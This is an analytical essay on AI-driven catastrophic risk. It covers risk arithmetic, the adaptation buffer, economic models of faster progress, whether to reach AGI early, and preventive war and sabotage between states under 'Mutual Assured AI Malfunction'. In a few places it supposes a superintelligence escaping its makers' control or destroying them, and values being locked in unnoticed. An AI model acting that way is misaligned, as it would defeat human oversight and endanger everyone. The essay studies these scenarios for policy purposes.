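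Delangue's argument seems strongest for companies with good engineers and software they can update quickly, and Papadatos's for nearly everyone else. But fast updates don't entirely remove the problem. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per release.

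### How risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose that each of n actors has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in 100,000, the total chance is about 1 per cent a year with 1,000 actors and about 63 per cent with 100,000, even though no individual actor is more dangerous.

This arithmetic underlies Bostrom's worry about the "apocalyptic residual", his term for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. p depends on how common such people are and how likely each is to succeed. A p of one in 100,000 could mean that one actor in 10,000 belongs to the residual and that each of them has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in any year.

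The assumption of independence is doubtful. A war, a new extremist movement or a widely shared set of instructions could make many people more dangerous at the same time. For example, suppose p is zero in nine years out of ten and one in 10,000 in the tenth. The average is still one in 100,000.

| Number of actors | Yearly chance if actors are independent | Average yearly chance if the danger falls in one year out of ten |
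|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.95% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The assumption hardly matters with a thousand actors, but with 100,000 it lowers the answer from 63 to 10 per cent, because the catastrophes are concentrated in the bad year, when the expected number is ten. Actors can also affect each other directly, since a failed attack may lead governments to tighten security and a successful one may inspire imitators.

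Any value for p is little more than a guess, because no small group has ever caused a catastrophe on this scale. Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and the money but failed to cause one. If p were one in ten million per actor per year, 100,000 actors would together produce a risk of only 1 per cent a year.

The probability p also varies from person to person. When the total risk is small, it is roughly the sum of the individual probabilities, so it depends on who gains the capability as well as how many do. If a company first gives a model to a thousand carefully vetted people, the next thousand may add far more risk than the first. But many people who download an open model will have neither the skill nor the wish to attack anyone. In biology, most would also lack a laboratory, so the number of downloads would greatly overstate n.

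The calculation is still useful when the total risk is small. In that range, if ten times as many people of the same kind gain a capability, the risk rises about tenfold, whatever the true value of p. The alarming figures for very large groups depend much more on the assumptions.

### The adaptation buffer

Even if a capability is bound to spread, people can still try to make it less harmful. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to adapt, between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability.

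Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government can monitor the most advanced models by concentrating on the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and such models keep getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that real nuclear controls have been easier to enforce because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

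In 2025 Toner thought that AI capabilities that first needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Epoch estimated the same year that this took a year or less. Open-weight models that run on rented machines arrive sooner still, so the buffer between a cyber capability first appearing and becoming widely available is now about six months.

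That lag is long enough to install a software patch, even for a hospital that is slow to update its systems. It is too short to replace old industrial equipment or to vaccinate most people against a new disease. AISI's cyber results don't measure the lag in biology, and nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement.

Defenders can have more time than the lag suggests, because they can start as soon as someone clearly forecasts a capability. Toner argued in 2025 that this point had already come for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. The laboratory trial with that year's models then found no clear benefit to novices. If the forecast was somewhat early, it gave defenders more time, as long as they acted on it.

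The buffer can also be shorter than it looks. Toner worries that new techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. Something close to this happened in August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. Other groups with enough skill and computing power could do more post-training on weights they have already downloaded.

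Toner accepts that adaptation might fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive at once, but she still prefers it to trying to restrict access indefinitely. Adaptation could be difficult where defences are slow to upgrade. If open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, a water company that needs three years to replace its control systems would have to start the work, and spend the money, based on a forecast made two and a half years before the first closed model could attack them.

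## An economic model of faster invention and total risk

If AI makes dangerous inventions arrive faster, each year will probably be more dangerous, but the total risk need not be higher, because the dangerous period may also be shorter. A century with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year carries a total risk of about 10 per cent, while a decade at 0.5 per cent a year carries about 5 per cent.

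In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this observation economically. They conclude that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. They define catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, which is much narrower than Bostrom's devastation of civilisation.

### From yearly hazard to the chance of survival

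The model starts from the hazard rate, δ, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. Over a very short time dt, the chance of surviving is 1 − δ dt. Multiplying these chances together over the whole future gives

S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ dt.

S is the probability that the catastrophe never happens, and X is cumulative risk. When X is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe. For example, a risk of 0.1 per cent a year for ten years gives an X of 1 per cent and a 0.995 per cent probability of catastrophe. The difference grows as X increases, and an X of 1 means a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe.

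Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep X finite. Any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of having survived halves about every 700 years.

### Crossing a dangerous stretch faster

Suppose first that all the danger is state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level may include both dangerous things, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protective ones, such as good vaccines. If technology keeps advancing, the world passes through every level once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can therefore add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

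X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA.

Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level of technology. If the speed doubles over some range of levels, the world spends half as long in that range and faces half the risk from it. The risk from all other levels stays the same.

This is true even if the period ahead is more dangerous than the present, because people would have reached those dangerous levels anyway and acceleration lets them leave sooner. People living through the acceleration would see the yearly risk rise, though, and might well conclude, mistakenly, that it had made survival less likely.

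The argument depends on the future becoming safer. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain, with or without a temporary acceleration. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make X finite, but the mathematics gives no reason to expect a safer future.

Halting technological progress doesn't help either if today's technology already carries some risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again. If this cycle repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe.

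A burst of progress that stalls halfway, however, can raise cumulative risk. Suppose AI brings the world ten years early to a level with a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, up from 0.1 per cent at the old level. If progress then slows so much that the world leaves the dangerous level no earlier than it would have without the burst, cumulative risk rises by about 4 percentage points. This could happen if AI quickly made pathogens easier to design but good protection against them had to wait for factories and clinical trials.

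The result also concerns only whether humanity survives in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note in conference slides that concern for the short term can still be a reason to slow down. Someone who cares mostly about the next twenty years may prefer to reach the dangerous levels later, even if the world then spends longer at them.

### Danger from the speed of development

Transition risk, the danger from introducing a technology, works differently. An example is switching on a powerful AI whose behaviour nobody can predict. To include this kind of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of development:

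δ = f(A) × Ȧ^ζ.

Here f(A) is how dangerous development is at each level of technology, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is how strongly the hazard responds to speed. Dividing by Ȧ, as before, gives

X = ∫ f(A) × Ȧ^(ζ − 1) dA.

If development becomes m times as fast, the yearly hazard rises by a factor of m^ζ, while the time taken falls by a factor of m. Cumulative risk therefore changes by a factor of m^(ζ − 1). It falls if ζ is below 1, stays the same if ζ is 1, and rises if ζ is above 1.

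The figures in this example are not from the paper. The example assumes that a set of technological advances would take ten years at the ordinary pace, with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, so the cumulative risk is 1 per cent. The world then makes those advances in one year instead.

| ζ | Yearly hazard during the fast crossing | Cumulative risk of the fast crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
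| 0.5 | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 3.2% |

When ζ is 0.5, the yearly hazard more than triples, but the total risk falls by about two-thirds. So evidence that the years before AGI will be more dangerous than earlier ones isn't enough to determine whether faster progress increases total risk.

It is natural to read Bostrom's urn as a case where ζ is 1. If a black ball is among the next hundred, drawing them faster brings it out sooner but doesn't change whether it is there. The economist Charles Jones makes the same assumption in two models of dangerous technology, one of which he compares to Russian roulette. In such models, society can reduce the risk by stopping for good before the worst experiments, but not by running the same experiments more slowly.

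### How the defence lag changes the exponent

Nobody has measured ζ, but whether it is high or low may depend on the defence lag. If one dangerous technology arrives each decade and defences take five years, an average of 0.5 technologies are undefended at any time. If they arrive ten times as often, the average rises to 5, unless the lag shrinks.

Suppose each undefended technology adds the same hazard per year, regardless of how many others there are. If technologies arrive ten times as fast, the yearly hazard is ten times as high. But each technology is still undefended for five years, so ten of them produce 50 technology-years of exposure, whether they arrive over a century or a decade. Their total risk is the same at either pace, which corresponds to a ζ of 1.

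If AI also makes defence ten times as fast, the lag falls to six months and the ten technologies produce only 5 technology-years of exposure. The yearly hazard is then no higher than before, and ζ is 0.

The lag could also get longer if the same people have to deal with every new danger. Suppose one group of experts needs five years to build defences against each technology and can work on only one at a time. If a new technology arrives every ten years, they always finish before the next one arrives. If one arrives every year, the first is undefended for five years, the second for nine and the tenth for 41. Total exposure across the ten technologies rises from 50 to 230 technology-years, equivalent to a ζ of about 1.7.

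Undefended technologies could also push ζ above 1 by making each other more harmful. For example, a government dealing with an epidemic might be less able to respond to a cyberattack on its hospitals.

The exponent ζ therefore probably differs between fields. It may be low for web browsers that update themselves and much higher for water companies' control systems, especially if many companies need the same few engineers at once. The general model can't replace evidence on each case, because that evidence is needed to estimate ζ.

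### The safest speed

If both kinds of risk exist and ζ is above 1 for the transition risk, going faster increases the transition risk and reduces the other. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives this tradeoff more prominence. The 2024 abstract emphasised that acceleration typically lowers risk, while the new one focuses on the growth rate that minimises risk, which it describes as "typically positive" and possibly high. Faster progress makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which more consumption means less safety.

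A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog article, explains that this safest rate can be finite when the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. However, the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The next table, also not from the paper, shows how much the answer depends on the mix of risks. Each row assumes a cumulative risk of 1 per cent at the ordinary pace and a ζ of 1.5 for the transition risk.

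| Risk at the ordinary pace | Safest speed | Total risk at the safest speed | Total risk at ten times the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% state, 0.1% transition | 6.9 times ordinary | 0.39% | 0.41% |
| 0.5% state, 0.5% transition | 1.6 times ordinary | 0.94% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% state, 0.9% transition | 0.37 times ordinary | 0.82% | 2.9% |

If most of the danger comes from technologies that already exist, a tenfold acceleration is close to ideal. If most of it comes from introducing new ones, the world would be safer at about a third of the ordinary pace. The safest rate is still positive in that case, as the paper says, but it would be right to slow down.

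2PM draws a much stronger lesson, that slowing progress usually makes disaster more likely once some danger exists. The result about a positive growth rate doesn't support this, because it rules out only stopping forever and doesn't show whether today's pace is too slow or too fast.

### When safety improves only with time

The 2024 paper also contains a counterexample to its own main result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose that the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor x, which falls as safety improves:

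δ = A × x, with x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k.

Technology grows faster when k is higher, but x depends only on calendar time. x might represent laws, habits and institutions that improve at a pace unaffected by technology. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k − 2). If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls quickly enough for cumulative risk to be finite, but if k is above 1, cumulative risk is infinite. An acceleration that moves k from below 1 to above it therefore reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

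The second, faster world is likely to go a long time before it suffers a catastrophe. Suppose that time is in years, that the hazard in both worlds begins at 1 per cent a year, and that k is 0.5 in the slow world and 1.5 in the fast one. The slow world has only about a 2 per cent chance of ever suffering a catastrophe. The fast world has a 17 per cent chance within a century and an 86 per cent chance within 10,000 years. Its hazard rate also falls every year, but after a century it is still about 0.1 per cent a year, a hundred times that of the slow world.

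The earlier result assumed a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. It fails here because AI will probably speed up software long before it speeds up treaty negotiations.

The counterexample is extreme in the other direction because it assumes that technology does nothing for safety. Real technology has produced vaccines and software that screens DNA orders. The world before AGI is probably somewhere between the two cases, where only some defences speed up along with the dangers.

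### Wealth and willingness to pay for safety

So far, the model gives no reason for the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that it falls because people become willing to spend more on safety as they get richer. Risk would then follow a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling. Economists have proposed the same pattern for pollution, with levels rising as a poor country industrialises and falling once its people are rich enough to prioritise clean air.

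In their model, a planner chooses what fraction of potential consumption people enjoy and gives up the rest for safety. In their main simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, while halving the fraction consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society whose technology doubled could therefore halve the hazard by keeping its old standard of living and spending all the gains on safety.

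Whether the planner sacrifices enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter γ. In the model, long-term survival has a positive probability only if γ is above 1. Even unlimited consumption then adds only a limited amount to wellbeing, so a rich society gains more from protecting its future than from consuming more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from economic research.

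The simulation begins in 1949 and has a hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year in 2024. The hazard rises until about 2049, then declines. The chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead in 2024 would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

These numbers cover centuries and are of little use for understanding the decade or so before AGI. In the long run the simulated hazard falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than 90 per cent of the remaining cumulative risk comes after 2049. The authors also make clear that they chose the parameters partly for convenience.

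*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises the same idea from Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model. Faster growth may increase the risk each year, but this can be worthwhile if society gets rich enough to "pivot hard to safety" sooner. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 model made the danger depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which its authors think answers his objection. It does answer the objection as stated, but the model still assumes that giving up consumption can reduce any risk far enough.

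A good policy response can also make acceleration safer when the danger is transition risk. Once the planner is already making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β / (γ − 1),

where β is how strongly the hazard responds to those sacrifices (it has nothing to do with the β for fishing out). With the simulation's values, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold rises from 1 to 5. Faster development is more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety.

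There are two reasons to be cautious about this. The threshold stays at 1 until the planner starts making sacrifices, which happens only around 2049 in the simulation. The formula also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. That is true of monitoring sewage for new pathogens, which covers every laboratory in the area, but not of protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and say that the effect of acceleration on transition risk remains ambiguous even with the best policy.

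They also make clear that real policy may be poor, in which case the benefit of acceleration may shrink or reverse. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a lack of coordination could prevent the Kuznets curve from appearing, as could the development of powerful AI whose values become fixed before anyone recognises the risk.

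The assumption of a single planner who sees the danger and acts on it immediately seems the weakest part of the case for hurrying, at least in the years before AGI. In reality there are many governments and companies, and each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. The paper also doesn't present its model as an argument against regulation. In the model, one of the main ways growth reduces risk is by making regulation strict sooner.

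### Whether to reach AGI before other dangers

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters. A superintelligence that shared human aims could help people deal with nanotechnology or engineered pathogens, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Humanity may therefore have to survive only one of these dangers if superintelligence comes first and goes well, but has to survive all of them if it comes last.

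In the model, reaching superintelligence sooner means fewer years of exposure to other risks, which seems to be a reason to hurry. But hurrying also leaves less time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, so it could add more risk than it avoids.

Stephen McAleese tries to compare the risk from superintelligence with other dangers in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on aligning AI with human aims lowers this by about one percentage point. On these guesses, a one-year delay would be worthwhile unless other dangers add more than about one percentage point of risk in that year.

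For the other dangers he uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. State risks such as nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters total about 0.003 per cent a year, roughly 300 times smaller than the gain from a year of research. Even the hazard of 0.1 per cent a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation would be ten times too small to justify hurrying.

The transition risks from other new technologies are much larger. Ord puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, unforeseen dangers at another 1 in 30, and other human-made risks at 1 in 50. McAleese combines these into about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. He concludes that hurrying AI development might help if these risks are higher than AI risk or increasing. Even so, he thinks an extra year of delay might be beneficial.

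If we spread the 8 per cent evenly over the century, one year of delay adds a risk of only about 0.08 per cent. The risk from the other dangers would have to be about twelve times as high before a year's delay did more harm than good. If AI makes dangerous technologies arrive ten or twenty times as fast in the years before AGI, and defences don't keep up, waiting could become as risky as McAleese's argument requires.

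But the case for hurrying is much stronger against delaying only the last step to AGI than against slowing all AI progress. If governments slowed all AI progress, they would also slow the arrival of weapons that depend on better AI, so the yearly danger might stay low. If they held back only the last step while weaker models kept improving and spreading, the world would spend longer in the pre-AGI window with the danger still growing.

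The estimate of one percentage point a year is also very rough, as McAleese says. If AI risk instead started at 10 per cent and took 50 years of research to eliminate, a year's delay would reduce it by only 0.2 percentage points, about two and a half times the 0.08 per cent risk from other dangers. A moderate rise in those dangers would then be enough to reverse the conclusion.

Delay could also do harm in other ways. McAleese worries that computer hardware would keep getting cheaper, so more groups could afford to build a superintelligence once they knew how, including some with no safety staff. A war between great powers in the meantime could make cooperation on AI harder. He also considers slowing other dangerous technologies at the same time, which would allow more time for AI safety without increasing exposure to those technologies.

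All of these figures concern superintelligence. If AGI comes first and can't yet protect people from engineered pathogens, those pathogens would remain a threat, and AGI could speed up their development. An argument for reaching superintelligence early is therefore weaker as an argument for reaching AGI early, unless the gap between the two is short.

Bostrom did not conclude that people should hurry. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of part of his book, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad on balance, partly because it would bring AI sooner. He judged the state risks before AI to be low relative to the transition risk from AI. More recently, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

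Bostrom accepted one argument for speed that is unrelated to total risk. Most people alive today will die within a century, and advanced technology might save some of them. Someone who cares only about present people might therefore accept a higher risk of extinction to get superintelligence sooner. Grace points out that this argument is weaker if there is a decent chance of greatly extending life by other means, since present people would then have much more to lose.

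She also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei to Bostrom's view that the risks before AI are low. We can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread between them. Some step between the formation of a star and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to pass. People call this step the Great Filter. If it is still ahead of us, we will probably fail at it too. The Filter is unlikely to be a superintelligence that destroys its makers and then colonises space, because we would be able to see that colonisation. On this argument, we should worry less about AI and more about whatever might destroy a civilisation before it builds a superintelligence.

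The objection depends on the filter being ahead of us, and it may well be behind us. One participant in the reading group suggested that the hard step was the origin of cellular life. Another replied that the known risks before AI don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which is some evidence that the filter is in the past. An AI could also destroy its makers and never leave its planet, in which case we would see nothing. Even if Amodei is right, we can't tell from the absence of visible alien civilisations whether the danger is concentrated in the last few years before AGI or spread over the centuries before it, and the case for hurrying depends heavily on this.

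## Whether states would strike first before a decisive system exists

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has a single planner, so it leaves out the possibility that one government attacks another. A state that would prefer peace might still attack for two reasons. It may fear that its rival is about to attack and that whoever strikes first will have the advantage. Scholars usually call an attack made for this reason preemptive. The state may also expect its rival to be much stronger in a few years and decide to fight while it can still win, which scholars usually call a preventive attack.

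### When it is dangerous to wait

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in 1978. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours may feel less safe and arm in turn, even if nobody wants a war. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. A state then can't tell whether its rival is preparing to invade, and it may lose the war if it waits to find out.

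Suppose two equal states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If whoever strikes first has a 55 per cent chance of winning everything, striking first is worth 45. An even split gives each state 50, so both prefer peace. If the chance is 70 per cent, striking first is worth 60. No division of 100 gives both states 60, so at least one would do better by attacking.

In her chapter of RAND's collection on the AGI race, Sarah Kreps argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders can't easily see how AI is advancing. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but much of AI progress is in code, data and private computing clusters. Companies also do most of the development, and a reckless move by one of them could start a crisis that no government wanted. Kreps attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to similar uncertainty about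 what the other side could and would do.

### When a rival is about to get stronger

Preventive war can happen even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces it to promises that nobody can enforce. A rising state could try to buy peace by promising its declining rival a generous share of whatever they dispute. But the rival knows that the rising state will want to renegotiate once it is stronger.

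Let B be the total value of what the two states dispute. R₁ and D₁ are what the rising and declining states could expect to get from a war now. R₂ is what the rising state could expect from a war in the next period, and δ discounts that for the delay. The rising state will not settle for less than R₂ once the next period comes, so the most it can credibly offer its rival today is B − δR₂. If this is less than D₁, the declining state fights. Rearranging gives Powell's condition for war:

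δR₂ − R₁ > B − (R₁ + D₁).

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what the two states would save by avoiding war.

For example, suppose that B is 100, that each side would lose 10 by fighting, and that a payoff next year is worth 5 per cent less than the same payoff now. The rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today, so its expected payoff from fighting now is 30 and the declining state's is 50. War would destroy the other 20. The rising state's chance of winning will eventually reach 70 per cent, and the table shows how the declining state's choice depends on how long that takes.

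| Time the shift takes | Rising state's chance of winning next year | Most the declining state can get by waiting | What it can expect from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 43% | 69 | 50 |
| 2 years | 55% | 57 | 50 |
| 1 year | 70% | 43 | 50 |

The total shift is the same in every row, but it causes a war only when it happens within one year. A year here represents the time between opportunities to attack.

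The losses from fighting also matter. If each side would lose 20 in a war, even the one-year shift would not cause one. If each would lose only 2, a rise from 40 to 47 per cent in one year would be enough. Forms of attack that bring small losses, such as sabotage, are therefore more tempting than invasions. Both states could easily lose more in a nuclear war than the dispute is worth, in which case neither would choose it, however sudden the shift.

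The two routes to war are closely related. According to Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), Powell treats a first-strike advantage as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. If a state holds back, its rival can strike first, and the state's chances of winning then fall as suddenly as if the rival had acquired a new weapon.

History is somewhat reassuring about preventive war. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the United States could see that a rival would soon become much more dangerous, yet it did not attack. But Karl Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that launched a disastrous war out of desperation.

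### Gradual, abrupt and uneven gains

How suddenly AI could shift power depends on how its benefits grow. Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one leading in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to preserve rough parity. The other nation can attack the leader's AI programme or wait.

If AI improves gradually with investment, the country that is behind should wait, because attacking would leave it worse off and it could live with the results of not attacking. But if a little more investment suddenly brings a decisive advantage, waiting might harm that country more than a war would, so it has a much stronger reason to attack.

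Pruet and colleagues illustrate an abrupt gain with military plans that contain a trap, where an attractive first move leads to a disaster that only a planner who looks far enough ahead can foresee. An AI that can look nine decisions ahead will miss a disaster that comes on the tenth, while a slightly better one will avoid it and can set such traps for others.

A government would rarely know in advance which kind of gain to expect. In the example above, suppose it thinks its rival's chance of winning will either jump from 40 to 90 per cent next year or rise only to 43. Attacking is worthwhile if the jump seems more than about 42 per cent likely. If each side lost only 2 from an attack that settled the matter for good, a 7 per cent chance would be enough. Exaggerated claims about AGI could therefore be dangerous in themselves. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military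 potential, but notes that companies seeking investment have strong incentives to do so.

Pruet and colleagues also mention a case between these two, "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few fields. This case is the most relevant to the years before AGI, since AI is already far better at some tasks than at others. They don't work out the incentives, which seem to depend on the field. A sudden lead in finding missile submarines would threaten a rival's survival and might justify desperate measures, although a working detection network would take many years to build. If the lead is in cyberattack, and the rival can copy it within months and has kept its nuclear forces off any network, the threat is smaller and waiting is probably rational.

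However, uneven progress could also make attacks easier. A state that is behind in AI overall might still have a model good enough to break into the leader's data centres. Under Powell's condition, a smaller shift in power would then be enough to make it attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Its authors are AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They argue that one state's bid for superintelligence would endanger its rivals, because the state would either lose control of the AI, putting everyone in danger, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else.

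Rivals would therefore try to stop the project, with anything from covert interference in training to strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none should bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. If it notices the project too late, it can no longer carry out its threat.

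Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the state that threatens sabotage. He thinks it 70 per cent likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If both hold, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. The figures are guesses, and lowering or raising all three by ten percentage points changes the result to 15 or 39 per cent.

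China has a reasonable chance of seeing American progress. Delaney doubts that American companies can keep Chinese spies out, and he expects even an explosion in AI research to last long enough for China to notice. But spies who discover what a model does today may not learn what its successor will do. Many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, so their government might dismiss accurate reports. Pruet and colleagues add that AI might make major discoveries inside a data centre while outsiders see almost nothing.

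Sabotage could probably do damage, but it is less clear whether it could stop a determined state. The options Delaney lists range from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear explosions. China is much more likely to use the milder ones, which would achieve less. Even a false claim to have planted malicious code, however, might stop the United States from trusting its own models with military work. Companies currently keep their AI chips in relatively few places, which makes them easier to attack, but over time the United States could move data centres underground or spread training across many sites.

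War in Powell's model also settles a dispute permanently, but a sabotaged state can rebuild with better protection and may retaliate. If the best Chinese models are about half a year behind, sabotage that caused a six-month delay would let China catch up. China would then have to keep pace or attack again.

Setting the red line is perhaps the hardest part, because companies can automate AI research a little at a time, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. For example, the share of research that Anthropic hands to its AI rose with no obvious moment to attack. A leader could keep every step too small to justify a response.

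Delaney replies that an unclear red line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility makes it more careful. China could also begin with small attacks, which would show where its red line was and leave time to negotiate. That seems plausible if the United States knows who attacked and why. If it doesn't, it may learn nothing about the red line, or retaliate against the wrong country.

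Some steps that would make MAIM work better have drawbacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. An attack would then be less likely to escalate, but for the same reasons it would be more tempting. Delaney notes that a government could deliberately leave its AI projects less secure so that rivals could watch them and, if necessary, sabotage them with cyberattacks instead of missiles. This would also make the models easier for terrorists to steal.

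MAIM also works only if AI progresses at a suitable speed. If progress is too fast, China may not react in time. If it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, and China has little reason to attack. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years could fall between these extremes, but nobody knows whether the actual transition will.

### What superior intelligence could win

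The argument so far assumes that AGI could bring an enormous military advantage. Weisiger (2025) doubts this in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the research centre Perry World House. He argues that war limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Similarly, even the cleverest player can't do better than chance at rock, paper, scissors against someone who chooses at random.

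Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is his main example of a brilliant plan. It worked, but the French and British could have cut off the attacking army if they had recognised the plan sooner. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available to Germany, but that gamble could still have failed.

Acting faster than humans would help an AGI in war, but Weisiger thinks the benefits of speed have limits too. Opponents develop countermeasures to any successful weapon, as both sides have done with drones in Ukraine. Heavy firepower would also keep destroying an AGI's equipment, so its army could fight only as well as factories could resupply it. Even a complete victory might not bring the desired result. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength.

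Weisiger concludes that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely, to the extent that policymakers agree with him. His case is persuasive for battles between well-armed states, but weaker for cyberattack, where he accepts that AGI could most plausibly outperform humans. For cyberattack, he relies partly on air gaps, which keep critical computers off outside networks. Yet Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, is widely thought to have crossed an air gap on a USB drive. His argument also wouldn't reassure a state that expects the leading state to lose control of its AI, because that danger doesn't depend on who would win a war.

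### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps thinks AGI could make relations between states more stable, and that the greatest danger lies in the years before it, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". In this period, states are deeply uncertain about their rivals' capabilities and intentions, and the longer it lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. Once AGI exists, it could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or new sanctions. She therefore prefers fast development, provided governments can follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of training.

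Kreps treats ambiguity as a state risk, in the growth model's terms, so a faster crossing would reduce it. But under Powell's condition a faster crossing can lead to war, because compressing the same shift in power into fewer years makes each year's shift larger. This is what turns peace into war in the table. Transparency doesn't solve the problem, because Powell's states fight even though they know each other's strength. Speed would help only if misjudgement were the main danger and the shift in power were fairly small.

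Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Shortening a 20-year wait to ten would remove a decade of uncertainty. If AGI is only a few years away, hurrying would gain much less.

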